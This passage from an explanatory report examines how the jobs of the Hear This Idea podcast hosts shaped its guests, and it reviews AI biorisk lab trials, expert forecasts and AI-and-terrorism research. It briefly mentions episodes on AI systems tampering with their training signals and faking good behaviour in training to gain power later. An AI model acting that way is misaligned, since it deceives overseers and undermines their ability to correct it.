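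Lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the conversations from the laboratory trial. It found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including about which materials to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now.

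### How much weight the forecasts can bear

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%.

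Forecasters have made two large mistakes, in opposite directions. They underestimated how soon AI would pass a hard virology test, and they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. This record gives little reason to trust their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, which are harder to check because the absence of such an epidemic in 2028 would barely help distinguish a true risk of 0.03% from one of 3%. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

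I'd trust the direction of these forecasts more than the numbers.

 

After Parry and colleagues told participants the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, participants had also given a forecast for the case where a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That assumption raised their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%. Participants saw laboratory results as relevant to the risk, but far from decisive.

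### Sceptics and their critics

Some researchers thought the whole case was weak well before the trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available research and found it immature, often speculative and limited in its methods and transparency. The trial met part of that criticism by using better methods, and its main result favoured the sceptics. More recent test results are mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to complete a full design task.

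Others think the trial tested the wrong people. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will give dangerous help to experts sooner than to novices, so a trial of novices would detect the danger too late. A report that Anthropic published in September 2026 offers some support for this. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, it describes five worrying cases in which the users were scientists rather than beginners.

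Righetti accepts much of this. He writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. He thinks researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, even though experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. He also wants a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmarks are still informative. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, and he thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money.

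Under his plan, companies could release models between trials and tighten the safeguards later if a trial went badly. He acknowledges this works only if they can still change or withdraw the model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. He therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

### "AI and Bomb Plots"

Righetti has also studied more conventional terrorism. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a GovAI technical report, distinguishes two ways future AI could make attacks more likely. It could give plotters more technical skill, which is what most evaluations test for, or make them harder to catch. Plotters might get better advice on avoiding attention, or no longer need to contact other people for help, and those contacts give the police a chance to find them.

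The second effect could matter a great deal, because law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots. Suppose, for illustration, that the police stop eight plots in ten. If they stopped only six, twice as many would go ahead, even if no plotter had become more skilled. A company that tests only a model's technical knowledge would miss this effect.

The historical cases in the report show that both effects are plausible, but not that AI is already causing them. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026), an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, finds limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally alters terrorism or makes terrorists much more capable, although it can make some of their activities more efficient. This is compatible with the GovAI report because that report is about future systems.

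Righetti's other work at GovAI includes a co-authored paper on how companies should describe their models' intended behaviour under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also includes a paper estimating how much cybercrime costs the world each year, a baseline needed to measure how much AI adds to that damage.

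## Did the hosts' jobs change who came on the podcast and how often it appeared?

The hosts' jobs probably affected who came on the podcast. In 2020, one episode in 20 featured somebody from a place where Moorhouse or Righetti has worked, and in 2023, seven in 17 did. Their jobs probably had less effect on the topics, since they were already interviewing people about effective altruism as undergraduates, and they turned to AI in early 2023, when many other people did too. Their work may also explain why episodes became rare after early 2024, though neither seems to have said so publicly.

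These counts come from the podcast's feed and go by publication date:

| Year | Numbered episodes | Mainly about AI or its chips | With someone from a host's workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An episode counts as mainly about AI if its title and notes deal chiefly with AI systems, their effects or the chips they run on. This excludes interviews where AI was one topic among several. The most borderline case is #75, which is counted although the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed introspection and infinite universes as well as conscious AI. The last column covers guests and guest interviewers whose show-note biographies list a past or present post at FHI, Open Philanthropy, Longview or GovAI, including those who appeared before a host worked there.

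### From Cambridge to effective altruism

Nearly all of the first eleven guests were staff or students at Cambridge. They talked about the Industrial Revolution, right-wing populism, corruption and, in one case, an undergraduate dissertation on gym membership. In the trailer, Moorhouse and Righetti said they would invite anyone with something interesting to say. One of their sample topics was the ethics of future people, which is central to longtermism. The third episode covered the "repugnant conclusion", a puzzle about whether an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one.

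The podcast began covering effective altruism in the spring of 2020. In April the hosts interviewed George Rosenfeld, who had founded a student charity, and Neel Nanda, a mathematics undergraduate active in the movement. In June they interviewed Eve McCormick, who co-directed the Cambridge effective altruism group. Neither host had joined FHI yet, so their interest in effective altruism can't have come from working there.

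Two later guests from that year are weaker evidence, because either host might already have started at FHI. Jaime Sevilla, a former FHI researcher, discussed forecasting in July, and SJ Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk came on in September. By then Moorhouse was also promoting the show to effective altruists. He posted "Four EA podcast episodes" on the EA Forum on 24 July 2020, and that September he asked its readers to suggest questions for the philosopher Peter Singer. An interview podcast is a good way to meet the people who hire researchers, so the show may have helped the hosts get their jobs rather than the other way round.

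For the next few months most guests came from charities, including the heads of Giving What We Can, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Good Food Institute, which supports alternatives to meat. In May and June 2021 the hosts released three episodes on energy and climate change, which Moorhouse called a "mini series". One guest was Matthew Ives, an economist on an Oxford Martin School programme about moving away from fossil fuels. Righetti did climate research with the same school, so this may be an early overlap between his work and the podcast.

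By January 2023, the hosts expected a normal episode to focus on effective altruism, which they had not required three years earlier. That month they released a four-hour interview with Damon Binder, a researcher and colleague of Righetti's at Open Philanthropy. They made it a bonus episode because it was "less focused on topics in effective altruism than normal".

### Biosecurity and AI

Between June and October 2022 the hosts released four episodes on biosecurity, the work of protecting people from dangerous pathogens, whether natural or engineered. The first was about metagenomic sequencing, a way to spot unknown pathogens by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The others covered risky biological research, synthetic biology and preparing for pandemics. Each episode included someone with a link to FHI. Janvi Ahuja, a doctoral student affiliated with the institute, helped interview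 the first guest and was a guest herself three months later.

A job seems to explain this choice of guests, but the hosts may simply have invited people from a group who knew one another, since four of the seven who took part had also been fellows of the same Johns Hopkins programme for young biosecurity researchers. The job explanation is also weaker because Righetti had left FHI by then, although Moorhouse was still in Oxford.

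Between the first two of these episodes, the hosts released a bonus conversation to celebrate 50 episodes. According to the show notes, they discussed future topics, dream guests, whether they should argue with guests more, and why the podcast exists. The notes don't include their answers or any rule for choosing guests.

The hosts explained why they turned to AI. In February 2023 they announced "a bunch of episodes on artificial intelligence" and put a reading of an 80,000 Hours article on AI catastrophe in their feed, writing that they didn't expect to introduce the problem better than the article had. In the notes to a March episode, they wrote that AI might become powerful enough to transform the world within our lifetimes, and that it could then cause a catastrophe unless people are very careful. They also mentioned "a crazy amount of progress" over the previous few months, and even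 weeks.

Six of the eight numbered episodes from #59 to #66 were about AI. The historian Chris Miller explained the chip industry, and Sevilla returned to discuss trends in machine learning. Ben Garfinkel, then acting director of GovAI, gave an overview of AI governance, and Michael Aird of the research group Rethink Priorities talked about strategies for reducing risk from AI. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, discussed the case for slowing AI down and reasons to doubt the usual argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, explained why an advanced AI might tamper with the signals meant to train it.

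ChatGPT had come out less than three months before the announcement, so the surge of interest in AI explains the timing at least as well as either man's career does. Moorhouse wasn't yet at Forethought, and Righetti was probably still at Open Philanthropy. The hosts had already covered AI in May 2021, when they interviewed the economist Phil Trammell about how it might change economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse later credited Trammell with an objection in their paper.

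Other interviews also covered topics that Moorhouse later wrote about. He conducted the interview with Sevilla, and asked how fast computing power for training was growing, how quickly algorithms were improving and whether data would run out. All three questions matter to the estimates in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". In September 2024, six months before the paper came out, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI discussed whether AI must automate research to cause explosive growth, and whether a lack of power or data would stop it first. Moorhouse may have been working on the paper by then, so the dates alone don't show whether the interview informed the research or resulted from it.

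The hosts' jobs don't seem to fully explain their choice of guests, though. Moorhouse wrote at length about space governance, but none of the 84 numbered episodes is mainly about it. Ord, whom Moorhouse assisted at FHI, has never been a guest, and neither has MacAskill or Bostrom. The guest list better matches Moorhouse's work on future generations. Between October 2021 and April 2022 the hosts interviewed a legal scholar who studies how law can protect future people, a policy researcher, and Lord Bird, who was promoting a Future Generations Bill in the UK Parliament.

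Only five of the 18 episodes after the 2023 series are mainly about AI. The others cover subjects such as malaria vaccines, indoor air quality, the conservative legal movement in the United States and the welfare of farmed animals.

### Colleagues as guests

FHI accounts for 11 of the 18 episodes with someone from a host's workplace. Anders Sandberg came on twice, the second time in front of an audience at an effective altruism conference in Cambridge. Aird also came on twice. Both times the hosts wrote that they knew him from FHI, which is the most direct evidence that a job led to a guest.

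The other three employers fit less neatly:

- **Open Philanthropy.** Righetti joined in December 2021, but apart from Binder's bonus episode nobody from there appeared until November 2023, when Michelle Lavery talked about how scientists study animal emotions. In 2024 Joe Carlsmith discussed whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, and Jacob Trefethen discussed research on neglected diseases. Matt Clancy, an economist there, joined an interview about funding innovation.
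- **Longview.** Carl Robichaud, who co-leads its nuclear weapons programme, was a guest in February 2023. Moorhouse may or may not have been a colleague yet.
- **GovAI.** Garfinkel appeared in May 2023 and Guive Assadi, a research scholar, in July. On the Hear This Idea website, a biography written after Moorhouse had moved to Longview still puts Righetti at Open Philanthropy. Righetti probably joined GovAI after both interviews, in which case the job can't explain them.

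These organisations all hire from a small community whose members often know one another. Someone who interviewed people about existential risk in 2023 would have met many GovAI and Open Philanthropy staff without working at either. It is surely easier to invite a colleague, but I doubt that explains most of the increase.

### Bioweapons and cyberweapons

The hosts' questions match their research most closely in two interviews that Righetti did alone. The first, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, was published in December 2023. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is a biodefence scholar who thinks policymakers underestimate how hard it is to make a biological weapon. According to a summary of the interview by her employer, George Mason University (2024), the main obstacle is specialised knowledge, and even a thorough grasp of civilian biology doesn't easily carry over to weapons work.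 She doesn't think AI removes this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

Righetti told listeners he wanted to hear her view because of the recent attention to AI and bioterrorism. He pressed her on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, and asked whether skill with one pathogen carries over to another. The laboratory trial he later helped lead tested whether AI could make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

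Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also described asking former Soviet and American weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. At first they thought it would be easy, but after she had them go through the process stage by stage, they decided it was much harder. Righetti added that such experts probably also overlook difficulties outside their own specialism. Virologists later made the worst forecasts of the laboratory trial, which supports his point.

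He told listeners that he liked her approach of working out what makes a task hard today and then asking what a new technology would need to do to change that. He hoped to see it used in other fields, and about 15 months later he used it himself in the episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. He said much of his interest came from how future AI might affect cybersecurity, but he and Smeets, a security researcher in Zurich, had deliberately spent most of the conversation on other topics.

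Smeets explained why attacks on physical infrastructure need more than good hackers. The attackers who sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, built a replica of part of the plant to test their code, which took nuclear scientists as well as programmers. By contrast, the criminals who attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got into its billing system but never reached the systems that run the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Righetti pointed out that it might have avoided the costly shutdown if it had been sure the attackers could go no further.

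At one point Righetti said he knew how hard it was to define terms in this field because he had tried to write questions about it. He probably meant questions for forecasters or a survey, which would make this a rare moment when his research visibly shaped an interview. It is less clear whether his research shaped the bioweapons interview, which came out almost a year before he publicly criticised OpenAI's biological tests. The interview could have grown out of work he was already doing, or it could have helped him decide to do that work.

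### Why episodes became rare

Having full-time jobs didn't by itself slow the podcast down. The hosts released between 17 and 20 numbered episodes every year from 2020 to 2023, never more than 58 days apart, while they finished their degrees, joined FHI and moved on to other jobs. The episodes also got longer, from a little over an hour on average in 2020 to nearly two hours in 2023. The 17 episodes of 2023 total about 33 hours, compared with about 23 hours for the 20 episodes of 2020.

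The change came in 2024, when no new episode appeared in the podcast's feed for 131 days after the interview with Carlsmith on 16 March. The hosts then released six episodes in the second half of the year, but only two in 2025. The interview with Smeets came out on 13 March, two days after "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", and the next episode followed 233 days later, on 1 November. In it, the economist Dean Spears discussed falling birth rates and the case for a larger population. The hosts wrote in the episode's notes, "We still intend to post new episodes, but less frequently from now." They called the break a hiatus and gave no reason for it.

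The most likely reason is that their research took up more of their time. From autumn 2024 Righetti published several pieces of work on AI and biology, and Moorhouse wrote several long papers with MacAskill. The hosts already had a producer and someone to make transcripts, so they were mostly left with reading, preparing and interviewing, which are hard to delegate and take time away from research. But they may also have tired of a project they started as students, which would fit the dates equally well.

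Moorhouse also hosts ForeCast, Forethought's podcast, so he can interview people as part of his job. That may be one reason he has less need of Hear This Idea. It probably doesn't explain the first drop in episodes, which began a year before his earliest listed article at Forethought.

Hear This Idea has not formally ended. Biographies of Moorhouse from 2026 differ on whether he is a current or former co-host. The interview with Spears was still the latest episode in the feed 155 days later, on 5 April 2026, and there is no sign of a newer one since.
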